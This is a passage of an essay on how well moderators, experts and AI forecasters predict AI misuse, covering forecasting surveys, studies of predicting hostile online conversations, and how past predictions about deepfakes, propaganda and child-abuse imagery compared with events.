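The same institute now runs a survey with questions closer to deployment failure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly rounds of forecasts from computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. In the round of May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

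Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. These events are far larger than anything the image bot is likely to cause. The question has not resolved.

The panel's question about cybercrime losses is closer to what trust and safety staff know, because the answer depends on how many people turn to fraud and how many victims believe them, as well as on what the models can do. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median predictions were $46 billion and $70 billion. Many panelists expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase. The FBI's total for 2026 will be an early check on these forecasts.

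Another of the panel's questions shows why exact wording matters. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count towards the forecast because the models were already out. Someone who had predicted that "governments will start blocking AI models" would have claimed a success. Professionals also make wording mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a framing error that readers found in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel.

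None of the panel's questions about harm appears to have resolved yet, but one about capability nearly did within weeks. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Forecasters still seemed to be underestimating AI four years after the tournament had begun.

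A different survey does have resolved questions about risk. Epoch AI analysed predictions about 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Their predictions were close on most tests of what models can do. They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts of a higher rating were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

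Forecasters did worse on the survey's one question about public opinion. They expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem to reach 2%, but it reached about 0.6%. Some of them had assumed that the public would soon be as worried as they were. One question proves little, but someone with wider experience of the public might avoid this kind of mistake about other people.

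### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, which also bears on whether forecasting is a separate skill. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses some questions generated automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and others taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the best language models 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters and projected that they would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems probably already had. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions.

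The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the newest AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. It also thought many of the questions were trivial, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the result, but these are fair criticisms of the design.

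AI systems may also be copying the market. On market questions they can see the current price, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked every entrant with enough resolved market questions and found none that clearly beat the price, after allowing for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. So a good score on these questions, whether by an AI system or a human, may show little more than sensible use of the market.

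The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the dated baseline by having people and bots answer the same new questions. In its spring 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 questions that the bots also faced. The bots could not see their answers. Metaculus had picked the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so that a lucky run on the shared ones could not earn a bot its place. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the teams' relative score is

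100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

where *b* is the bots' probability and *h* is the humans'. A score below zero means that the humans did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which means they gave the true outcome roughly 18% less probability than the humans did. By spring 2026 the average had risen to −1.25, as Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports.

The bots came closer still in the latest contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts them at −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Good Judgment's July statement that Metaculus's professionals led by a large margin is now out of date. The results of the two tests now agree in direction, although the human team has not yet lost one of these contests.

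Metaculus also found that combining more forecasts doesn't always help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten alone. Similarly, ten moderators who know the kind of community involved may be more useful than three hundred employees who have never visited one.

The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects the round to repeat the old design and its faults. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, though he has since begun working with a company that builds AI forecasters. By August, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to bots and humans.

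This is weaker evidence that forecasting is a separate skill than it first seems. A language model has never moderated a forum, but it has learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it about how people behave online, and the best forecasting systems also search for current information. That such systems can match people with outstanding records shows that public information and good method are enough for questions with a public record. A moderator also knows things that no search will find, such as which groups on her server have fallen out, or what its members tried last month and gave up on.

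AI forecasters may nevertheless change what a company needs from her. Until recently, hiring superforecasters for one problem could take weeks and cost thousands of dollars (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). A product team can now get a competent probability for almost any well-defined question immediately, but it still has to think of the right questions, such as the one about wet shirts.

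### Where this leaves moderators

Neither the tournament nor the panel recruited moderators or trust and safety staff as a group. Some participants may have run a forum, but nobody has reported those people's scores separately. The results therefore cover AI researchers, economists and skilled generalists, and apply to moderators only to the extent that moderators resemble them.

The questions also differ, since most concern what AI will be able to do, how much something will cost, or what governments will decide. Understanding how AI companies work helps in predicting a model's score on a mathematics test, but for predicting whether users will get around a filter, it helps to have watched users do so. A moderator may see this many times a year, which may give her the chance to learn from experience that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs. Tetlock's political experts often had to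 wait years to find out whether they were right.

The poor showing against simple rules is the hardest result to apply to a launch. One such rule predicts that past conditions will continue. Nobody has misused the image bot before its release, so the rule predicts no misuse, and it might be wrong within a day. A better starting point would be the share of similar launches that led to serious abuse. Somebody has to decide which launches are similar, and Microsoft chose badly when it took Xiaoice as a guide to Tay. A veteran could help choose similar launches even if she is poor at estimating the final probability.

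Other findings probably do carry over. The form of a question can easily skew the answers of people with no practice in giving probabilities. In the public survey that accompanied the tournament, asking for the risk of human extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude, according to a comment on the institute's announcement. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect among the experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested that. Moderators asked for percentages for the first time may respond more like the public, although the chance of a swimsuit loophole is much easier to imagine than that of extinction.

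Combining answers should help moderators too, provided that their errors differ. Five people who moderate the same forum have seen the same feuds and will tend to make the same mistakes, so their median answer may be hardly better than one person's. A panel of five moderators from different platforms would be better.

Product launches suit forecasting tournaments better in some ways than the subjects researchers have chosen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that tournaments fit existential risk badly because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Everyone would know within weeks whether users had found the image bot's swimsuit loophole.

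The forecasts would have to be conditional on the bot's design, though. A company deciding whether to make the pictures private needs a forecast for each version, but it will release at most one, so at least one forecast will never be scored. Alexander lists conditional questions like these among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can handle, and almost everything a product team would want to know before a launch is a question of this kind.

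## Whether moderation work teaches people to predict behaviour

Experience of judging people doesn't always make someone good at predicting them, so a moderator who judges hundreds of strangers a week may not learn to do so, even after years. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman recalls assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how the man would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. By contrast, the fire commanders his co-author Klein had studied could often sense that a house was about to collapse.

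The two psychologists explained the difference by their two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be predictable, with cues that reliably indicate what happens next, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, so practice can't make up for a lack of regularity.

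An environment can have regular patterns and still produce uncertain outcomes. Good poker players lose many hands, and a moderator who is wrong about three threads in ten may still be skilled.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Moderators face a milder version of this problem. A moderator who locks a thread because she expects a fight never learns whether one would have happened. If she posts a warning and someone responds angrily, she will probably feel that she was right, though the warning may have provoked him.

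### What each job could teach

Kahneman and Klein did not discuss moderators, so applying their conditions to each kind of community veteran means reasoning from what the job involves.

Paid frontline moderators get a great deal of practice at classifying posts, but they rarely learn what the poster did next. If anyone reviews a decision, they probably check whether the moderator applied the rule correctly. Moderators may also not stay long, if the nine months that Willner gave for Airbnb's outsourced teams is typical.

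Volunteer moderators have a better chance to learn. They belong to the communities they moderate, and many keep taking part in the conversations, so they can see what happens next. They deal with the same people repeatedly, which makes the environment more regular. But some of what they learn will apply only to those people.

Investigators mostly study abuse that has already happened. But when a platform bans a network of accounts and the network returns under new names, they see how determined people adapt. This feedback is useful, though they may get it only a few times a year. Policy staff may wait months to see what a new rule does, and by then the platform has changed in other ways too.

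Former trolls may have had the best feedback, because a troll learns within minutes whether anyone has reacted to a provocation and can try again the same evening. But this teaches him little about how many other people will bother to troll, which is what a company most needs to know.

### Nine Wikipedia administrators

Some volunteer moderators have described how they try to predict behaviour. In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Schluger, Chang and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators for about an hour each. Wikipedia's community elects its administrators, and these nine moderated talk pages, where editors argue about what an article should say. The researchers asked each administrator to recommend others, so the nine may all come from one circle of acquaintances.

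All nine believed they could foresee some conversations turning hostile. Four were confident they could do it anywhere on Wikipedia. Another four thought they could do it only in specific contexts, and with low confidence. The last thought they could do it only for a handful of topics and for people they knew personally.

They also relied on different cues. Five of the nine judged by what people wrote and their tone. One gave the example of an editor who opens with "Hey, why did you undo my edit?", which isn't uncivil but starts the conversation badly. The other four relied entirely on background facts, such as the topic, the number of people involved and who they were.

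The Wikipedia administrators had plenty of practice at predicting behaviour but got poor feedback. Wikipedia's software gave them no easy way to follow a single discussion. One administrator knew of 60 or 65 continuing conversations that would always be at risk, and usually waited for someone to ask for help or happened to notice something. Another felt "okay at gauging" whether a discussion would go wrong, but often moved on from topics that weren't interesting and so could miss it when one did.

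An administrator who leaves a conversation early may later learn from a complaint or a noticeboard that it escalated, but she will almost never learn that it ended quietly. She would then hear about her correct predictions of trouble more often than her false alarms, and could come to think that such predictions are usually right.

The administrators could also change the outcome they were predicting. Wikipedia's rules don't let them punish anyone before an offence, so when they expected trouble, some joined the discussion to steer it back on topic or reminded people to stay civil. Several thought this often worked. One had mostly stopped doing it, because editors assume that an administrator who appears in an argument is about to punish someone. If a conversation stays civil after a reminder, nobody can tell whether the reminder worked or the prediction was wrong.

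Schluger and colleagues also showed the administrators a program that scores how likely a conversation is to turn hostile. The administrators read several conversations unaided, then saw the scores and said they mostly matched their own impressions. Agreement with an imperfect program is weak evidence of accuracy, and the researchers did not check the administrators' predictions against what happened. One administrator thought a score was too high because the person involved would probably "rage quit" instead of posting an insult. The program forecast only hostile comments, so it could not distinguish an argument that cools down from one that drives somebody off the site.

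Ordinary users also say they can tell when a discussion is about to turn uncivil. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) surveyed 47 users of ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, after a month of testing a tool that warned them of rising tension. All 47 reported some intuition for when incivility was coming, though 79% were at least somewhat unsure of it. They had volunteered for a study of incivility, so they may be more attentive to it than most users. Still, the administrators' belief in their own foresight does not by itself distinguish them from the people they moderate.

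### Two civil openings

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) measured how well people can predict which polite conversations will lead to a personal attack. It used 1,270 Wikipedia conversations, matched in pairs from the same talk page. Both conversations in a pair began politely, but in one of them, one of the two people who had opened it later made a personal attack. For 100 of the pairs, people saw only the first comment and first reply from each conversation and chose which one they thought would end in an attack. Three people judged each pair, and the majority was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

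The people who took this test can't be treated as a sample of moderators. Zhang and colleagues describe them only as volunteers who didn't write the paper, and don't report whether any of them had moderated anything. They thank colleagues and members of the Wikimedia Foundation's anti-harassment programme for help with annotation, but don't identify who took this test. They also call the setting informal. With 100 pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 63% to 81%.

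The 72% also belongs to groups of three. If each person is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

This equals 0.72 when *p* is about 0.65, so one person alone may have been right only about 65% of the time, or somewhat more if the three tended to make the same mistakes.

The study is better evidence that online arguments are regular enough to learn from. Openings with direct questions, or with sentences beginning with "you", more often led to attacks. Greetings, thanks and hedges such as "I think" were more common in conversations that stayed civil. A simple program that used such cues picked the right conversation in a pair 61.6% of the time. It did no worse on the 282 pairs in which the attack came after the fourth comment, where it was right 67.4% of the time. So a moderator could learn something from the first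 two comments, though they leave a lot unexplained.

The results are less encouraging for administrators who rely on background facts. A program that used only the editors' experience and whether they were anonymous scored 51.2%, about the same as guessing. However, the test limited how useful background facts could be. Some topics attract far more hostility than others, but both conversations in each pair came from the same page, so the topic was little help. The program also had no information about which editors disliked each other.

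### One comment at a time

Moderators watch a conversation develop and have to decide when to worry, rather than comparing two conversations knowing that exactly one will go wrong. Newer studies use a task closer to what moderators do, in which a person or program reads one comment at a time and may raise an alarm at any point before the attack.

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models in this way. Google's small Gemma2 9B model did best overall and was right about 71.0% of conversations on ChangeMyView and 69.2% on Wikipedia. None of the 13 had more than 14 billion parameters, so these scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do. The scores also can't be compared directly with the 72% from the pairs, because the models judged each conversation separately, had to choose when to raise the alarm, and saw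 much more than the opening. They had more chances to make a mistake, since a single false alarm at any point made the whole forecast wrong.

The definition of the outcome also differs between the two sites. On Wikipedia, paid online workers decided whether a comment was a personal attack. On ChangeMyView, a conversation counted as hostile if a moderator had removed a comment for rudeness. A ChangeMyView moderator might predict that outcome well partly because she knows what her colleagues remove.

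*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, May 2026), a follow-up, reports people's scores on the same task. Nine university students played it as a game. After a short warm-up, each student read ten ChangeMyView conversations in one round and ten different ones in the next. They could reveal the next comment or guess that the conversation would end in an attack, and they learned after each conversation whether they had been right. Half of the conversations ended in an attack.

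Between the two rounds, the students' false alarms fell from 24.4% of the civil conversations to 15.6%, and the share of attacks they predicted rose from 48.9% to 55.6%. Their overall accuracy rose from 62.2% to 70%. Gemma2 raised false alarms in 36.2% of the civil conversations from the same sample. The students seemed better at predicting when an argument would cool down. After 61% of Gemma2's alarms, its estimate of the danger fell with the next comment, compared with 24% of the students' alarms.

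Kahneman and Klein would predict this pattern when people practise with quick, clear feedback, but the evidence is thin. The improvement amounts to seven more correct answers out of 90, which could easily be luck. No group played without feedback, so the students may simply have got used to the game. They weren't moderators, though their scores suggest that people can predict behaviour fairly well without having moderated anything. If the improvement is real, half an hour of the game may have given the students better feedback than the administrator who kept walking away got in months.

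### What an alarm is worth

Researchers usually choose the conversations in these tests so that half go wrong, a far higher share than on a real forum. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial. The share of conversations containing one would be higher, since most conversations have several comments.

Suppose that 5% of conversations end in an attack, and that a moderator raises an alarm for 72% of the conversations that will end in one (her sensitivity) and stays quiet about 72% of those that won't (her specificity). Out of 1,000 conversations, 50 will end in an attack, and she catches 36 of them. She also raises false alarms for 28% of the other 950, or 266. So 36 of her 302 alarms, about 12%, are correct.

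In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, and *b* the base rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

False alarms matter because harmless cases are so common. The students and the model had almost the same accuracy when half the conversations went wrong, but their alarms would not be equally useful on this imaginary forum. The model's rates in this table come from the full set of test conversations.

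| Judge | Attacks caught | False alarms among civil conversations | Correct alarms if 5% of conversations go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary moderator | 72% | 28% | 12% |
| Students, second round | 55.6% | 15.6% | 16% |
| Gemma2 9B | 76.1% | 34.3% | 10% |

The 72% from the paired test does not carry over directly to this calculation, because a person comparing two conversations knows that one of them will go wrong and only has to decide which looks worse. Judging one conversation alone also requires deciding how bad it must look before raising an alarm, and 72% on pairs is compatible with many combinations of sensitivity and specificity. If apparent hostility follows bell curves of equal width for conversations that go wrong and those that don't, a common textbook assumption, 72% on pairs corresponds to about 66% sensitivity and 66% specificity on single conversations. About 9% of alarms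 would then be correct. A real moderator could do better because she could also use the topic, which the pairing had largely removed as a clue.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on how people respond to an alarm. The imaginary moderator would save a lot of time by reading 302 conversations instead of 1,000, and she would still find 36 of the 50 attacks. But a company that postponed a release at every such alarm would mostly be postponing harmless products. People can stop heeding alarms even when a false one is only a minor nuisance. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 62% of the users said that false alarms were a common problem with the warning tool, and one complained that it "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension".

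### From a thread to a launch

A moderator who is good at reading threads may still be bad at predicting what the public will do with a new product. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals being skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they think is the rule. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman was particularly concerned about people who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and then feel equally confident about long-term ones.

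Launches give quicker feedback than long-run politics, where Kahneman and Klein thought that Tetlock's experts had attempted the impossible. But predicting a launch still differs from predicting a thread, where the moderator judges whether one of a few people will lose his temper. If a million people can use the image bot, and each independently has a one in 100,000 chance of trying to degrade a stranger's photograph, somebody will almost certainly try, so knowing who is short-tempered no longer helps. The company needs to know whether ten people will do it or ten thousand, which depends on the filter, the audience and how quickly the idea spreads.

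Some parts of moderation work are closer to practice in predicting behaviour than reading threads is, because the moderator soon sees at least part of how a crowd responds to a change. When she bans a word, she can see within hours what people type instead. When a platform adds a feature such as polls or voice rooms, she sees members use it in ways nobody intended. When a popular post brings thousands of strangers to her forum overnight, she finds out which of her rules depended on everyone knowing each other.

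Such changes are also much rarer than arguments. A moderator may watch thousands of threads in a year but only a few dozen of these changes, and she misses any evasion that works well enough to go unnoticed. Trust and safety staff who have worked on many launches may have seen more, and on a larger scale. Someone who has spent eight years removing reported posts may have seen hardly any, so years of service are a poor measure of relevant practice.

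The moderator in the image-bot example has probably had good practice for part of her prediction. In eight years of running a forum, she has often seen people rephrase a forbidden request, so her expectation that users will move from asking for nudity to asking for a swimsuit and then a wet shirt deserves some trust. Her expectation that this will happen within days has less support, because her forum is much smaller than a social network and she has never seen this filter. She may still feel equally sure of both, because her story is very coherent, and Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often comes from a story's coherence.

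## What misuse specialists predicted about AI, and what happened

Between 2019 and early 2025, at least four groups of people who knew about crime, propaganda or online abuse recorded what they expected AI to do in their field, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions against events. Some of these people were volunteer moderators or trust and safety staff, but others were police officers, academics and machine-learning researchers, so the predictions only partly show how well community veterans forecast.

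None of the groups gave a probability for a precisely defined event, so we cannot calculate their Brier scores or tell whether they were well calibrated. We can still check whether the failures they named occurred, whether they ranked those failures sensibly, and how well they judged timing and scale.

### Two obstacles to keeping score

Data on outcomes usually comes from incident databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects public reports of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and groups reports of the same event into one incident. A case enters the database only if someone discloses it, a journalist or another writer covers it, and someone submits the story. One person compiled about half of the reports, so their interests may affect which kinds of harm look common.

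Uneven press coverage can make the less common type of victim look more common. Suppose faked nude pictures of 1,000 schoolgirls and 50 celebrities circulate, and the press reports 1% of the school cases and 60% of the celebrity cases. The database would then contain 10 school cases and 30 celebrity cases, and a moderator who had correctly predicted that most victims would be unknown teenagers would appear to be wrong.

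Trends have a similar problem, because the number of recorded incidents depends on both how many happen and what share people record. If incidents double and the share recorded triples, the database shows a sixfold rise.

The other obstacle is that acting on a warning can prevent the event it describes, as closing the image bot's swimsuit loophole would. Seven of the fifteen Reddit moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* said AI-generated posts had become less common after their communities restricted them. The restrictions may have worked, or the problem may have been fading anyway.

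One way to check whether a warning was right is to look at systems without the precaution. If people blocked by a commercial image generator's filter make the predicted pictures with freely downloadable models, the warning was sound and the filter only moved the abuse elsewhere. If the pictures don't appear there either, the warning was probably wrong.

### A ranking of future crimes

In February 2019, University College London brought 31 people together for two days to rank the crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, ten came from police, defence and government, and seven came from companies. The organisers had collected examples from research, news and fiction, and participants could add their own.

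Working in groups of four to six, the delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid whose columns had 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 spaces. Most crimes therefore had to go near the middle, which saved the groups from arguing over small differences. They filled in separate grids for the harm a crime would do, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was, and how hard it would be to defeat. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to 3, averaged the groups' scores, put the four scales on a common footing, and combined them:

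severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The first sum represents the crime's chance of success and the second represents its consequences. The ranking used the smaller sum, so a crime had to score high on both to rank high.

Faked audio and video of real people ranked as the most worrying crime. The other five in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages tailored to the victim, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news.

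Several of these have happened. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said that an employee of the engineering firm Arup had paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and write ransom demands tailored to each. No terrorist seems to have used a driverless car as a weapon, but the forecast runs until 2034.

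It is harder to say whether the order was right, because the severity score combines likelihood with damage and can't be checked by counting incidents. The delegates were also following the news. During the workshop, a story broke about a new text generator that its makers considered too dangerous to release, and the organisers cited it as support for rating fake news highly achievable. They acknowledged that anxiety about election interference had probably influenced the rankings too.

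The list's most serious fault is that it had no category for sexual images made of someone without consent, although the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub had written three months earlier about being the target of a pornographic deepfake. The closest entry was perhaps AI-assisted stalking, which also covered abuse within relationships. The delegates put it in the lowest group because each case harms one person and they saw no meaningful way for it to operate at scale. But a tool that makes it easy to degrade one person can harm thousands if thousands of people use it. A forum moderator, who sees individual harassment every week, might have objected to the delegates' reasoning, though nobody can know whether one moderator would have changed the ranking.

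The delegates also put forgery of art and music at the very bottom because AI was still bad at it, which was a weak reason for a forecast covering 15 years.

### Propaganda by language model

In October 2021, researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University held a two-day workshop on influence operations, which are covert or deceptive attempts to shape opinion. The 30 participants were experts on disinformation, AI and policy, and included Yoel Roth, who then ran Twitter's work against manipulation of the platform. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) built on these discussions but did not present its conclusions as the participants' consensus.

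They expected seven changes. More people, and more kinds of people, would spread propaganda, and firms that sell it would become more important. Campaigns would grow, and existing methods, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others, would get cheaper. New methods would appear, such as chatbots that persuade people one at a time. Messages would become more convincing, and investigators would find them harder to detect because accounts would no longer paste identical text.

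Much of this follows from an argument about cost. Suppose a propagandist earns *w* an hour and writes *L*ₕ posts in that time, so that *n* posts cost *nw*/*L*ₕ. If he uses a model and only a share *p* of its drafts is usable, he has to read *n*/*p* drafts. Reading *L*ᵣ drafts an hour, he costs his employer *nw*/(*pL*ᵣ). Leaving aside the small cost of running the model, it saves money if

*L*ᵣ / *L*ₕ > 1/*p*

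If one draft in five is usable, the model saves him time as long as he can read five drafts faster than he can write one post.

Some of the predicted behaviour had already occurred on a small scale. In October 2019, a medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to Idaho's public consultation on its Medicaid programme, and volunteers later couldn't tell them from comments by people. In 2022, a researcher trained a model on 4chan posts and used it to publish more than 30,000 new ones there.

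Goldstein and colleagues had "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations, but they described their projections about the technology as plausible futures rather than explicit forecasts, and they gave few dates. They left open when easy-to-use text generators would become publicly available, and their summary of the situation in 2022 lists no free online tool for producing the best available text at scale. Both passages were still in the report when it came out in January 2023, although OpenAI, where some of them worked, had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

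The companies' own reports show some of what happened next. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert campaigns that had used its models: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one from a commercial firm in Israel. The operators used the models to write comments and articles, translate text and fix code, but OpenAI saw no sign that using its models had meaningfully increased their audience. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake personas for several clients and used Claude to decide when an account should comment, like or share.

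If one documented case is enough to count a change as having happened, at least four of the seven had happened by then: propaganda firms were using the models, campaigns were producing more text, old methods had become cheaper, and a new one had appeared. That is a low standard, and the campaigns' lack of an audience is more informative. The argument about cost was sound, but the cost of writing may not have been the main limit on most campaigns, which also need accounts that platforms don't remove and readers who pay attention.

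We may never know whether the prediction about detection was right, because the published cases include only those that somebody detected. The record would look much as it does now even if AI has made most propaganda undetectable.

### What Reddit moderators expected

Of the four groups, the moderators in the Reddit study are the most similar to the moderator in the image-bot example. Together they moderated more than 100 communities, the largest with over 32 million members. The researchers chose communities that restricted AI content, so these moderators were probably more worried about it than most.

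The moderators mostly described abuse they were already seeing. Automated accounts using ChatGPT had attacked one community. A moderator of r/news described an attempt to sway opinion with accounts that had first built a good reputation by posting automated comments. On r/CryptoCurrency, companies disguised advertisements as research by ordinary users. The moderators reported current abuse well, but that is easier than predicting what comes next.

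A moderator of r/changemyview, a debating forum, worried that AI would make trolling easier but expected to cope because trolls there were not hard to spot. The study recorded a low level of concern for both moderators from the forum and listed the loss of human connection as the main threat they saw.

From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on that forum for about four months to test whether AI could change users' minds. The accounts posted well over a thousand comments, some in the voices of invented people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The moderators found out in 2025, when the researchers told them. Members were outraged, according to *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*.

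The moderators had understood their members well. Members were upset because they had come to talk to other people, and this was the harm the moderators cared about most. The moderators were also confident they could spot trolls, but knowing how trolls behave was little help against AI accounts that wrote plausible, civil arguments.

Other moderators misjudged the trend or made predictions that nobody can score. By the summer of 2023, a moderator of r/CryptoCurrency thought the problem had calmed down since the start of the year. But in May 2025, Reddit's chief executive said AI-generated content was the worry he heard most often from users and moderators. A moderator of r/AskHistorians expected AI to be unable to do historical work for the foreseeable future, until it gained "a sense of truth, or at least coherence". That prediction has no date, and with its last clause it fits almost any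 outcome. It was also about the technology, and moderating a history forum does not give someone special expertise in that.

An r/news moderator made the safest prediction, that "there has to be a lot that we're missing," and also expected AI content to become more sophisticated over time. The Zurich experiment fits both statements, but it can't show how much else the moderators missed.

### Five fields, one or two years ahead

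Kelley and colleagues' workshops are the best test of trust and safety specialists' forecasts. Google hosted a separate workshop for each of the five fields, with eight to ten people from companies, charities and universities. Participants filled in their cards after a presentation on generative AI, so they knew more about the technology than most moderators would. The predictions covered up to two years, and the last workshop was in January 2025, so the final predictions run until January 2027.

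The most alarming forecast came from child-safety specialists, who expected AI-generated material to overwhelm the existing system for detecting abuse images, including new images of people whose abuse as children had been recorded years before. Platforms find most known abuse images by hashing, which means computing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file and comparing it with a list. For years only several hundred thousand images circulated, and people shared the same ones repeatedly, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list.

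The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American reporting hotline, counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. This increase is weaker support for the specialists' predictions than it seems, because Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained nothing that investigators could act on, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*.

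Amazon had been checking its AI training data. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reported that all 380,000 of the company's reports from the first half of 2025 concerned known images of real victims found in that data, and none concerned AI-generated images. For six months, newspapers had treated the hotline's figures as evidence of a huge volume of AI-generated material.

Riana Pfefferkorn and her colleagues at Stanford had predicted this kind of confusion in an earlier study of the hotline. The hotline's form has a single box for "Generative AI", which a company might tick for a new fake, a text request, or an old photograph in a training set. The researchers also expected companies to report too much because failing to report is so risky. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* mentions the warning. The prediction was among the most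 successful in this field, and it came from people who understood the form and the companies' incentives.

Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain for 2025, six times the 2024 figure and 85 times the 2023 figure. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) gives the same increase as more than 8,400% in two years. Just over 7,000 of these reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and about 30,000 more concerned attempts to generate it. More than 12,000 were again about abuse images in training data, so the total is not a count of AI-made images.

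The hotline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, compared with more than 20 million the year before. AI-linked reports other than Amazon's made up about 2% of the total, so the number of reports alone does not show that AI has overwhelmed the system. The specialists could still be right, because an unfamiliar image takes longer to assess than one that software recognises, and investigators may have to work out whether a real child is in danger.

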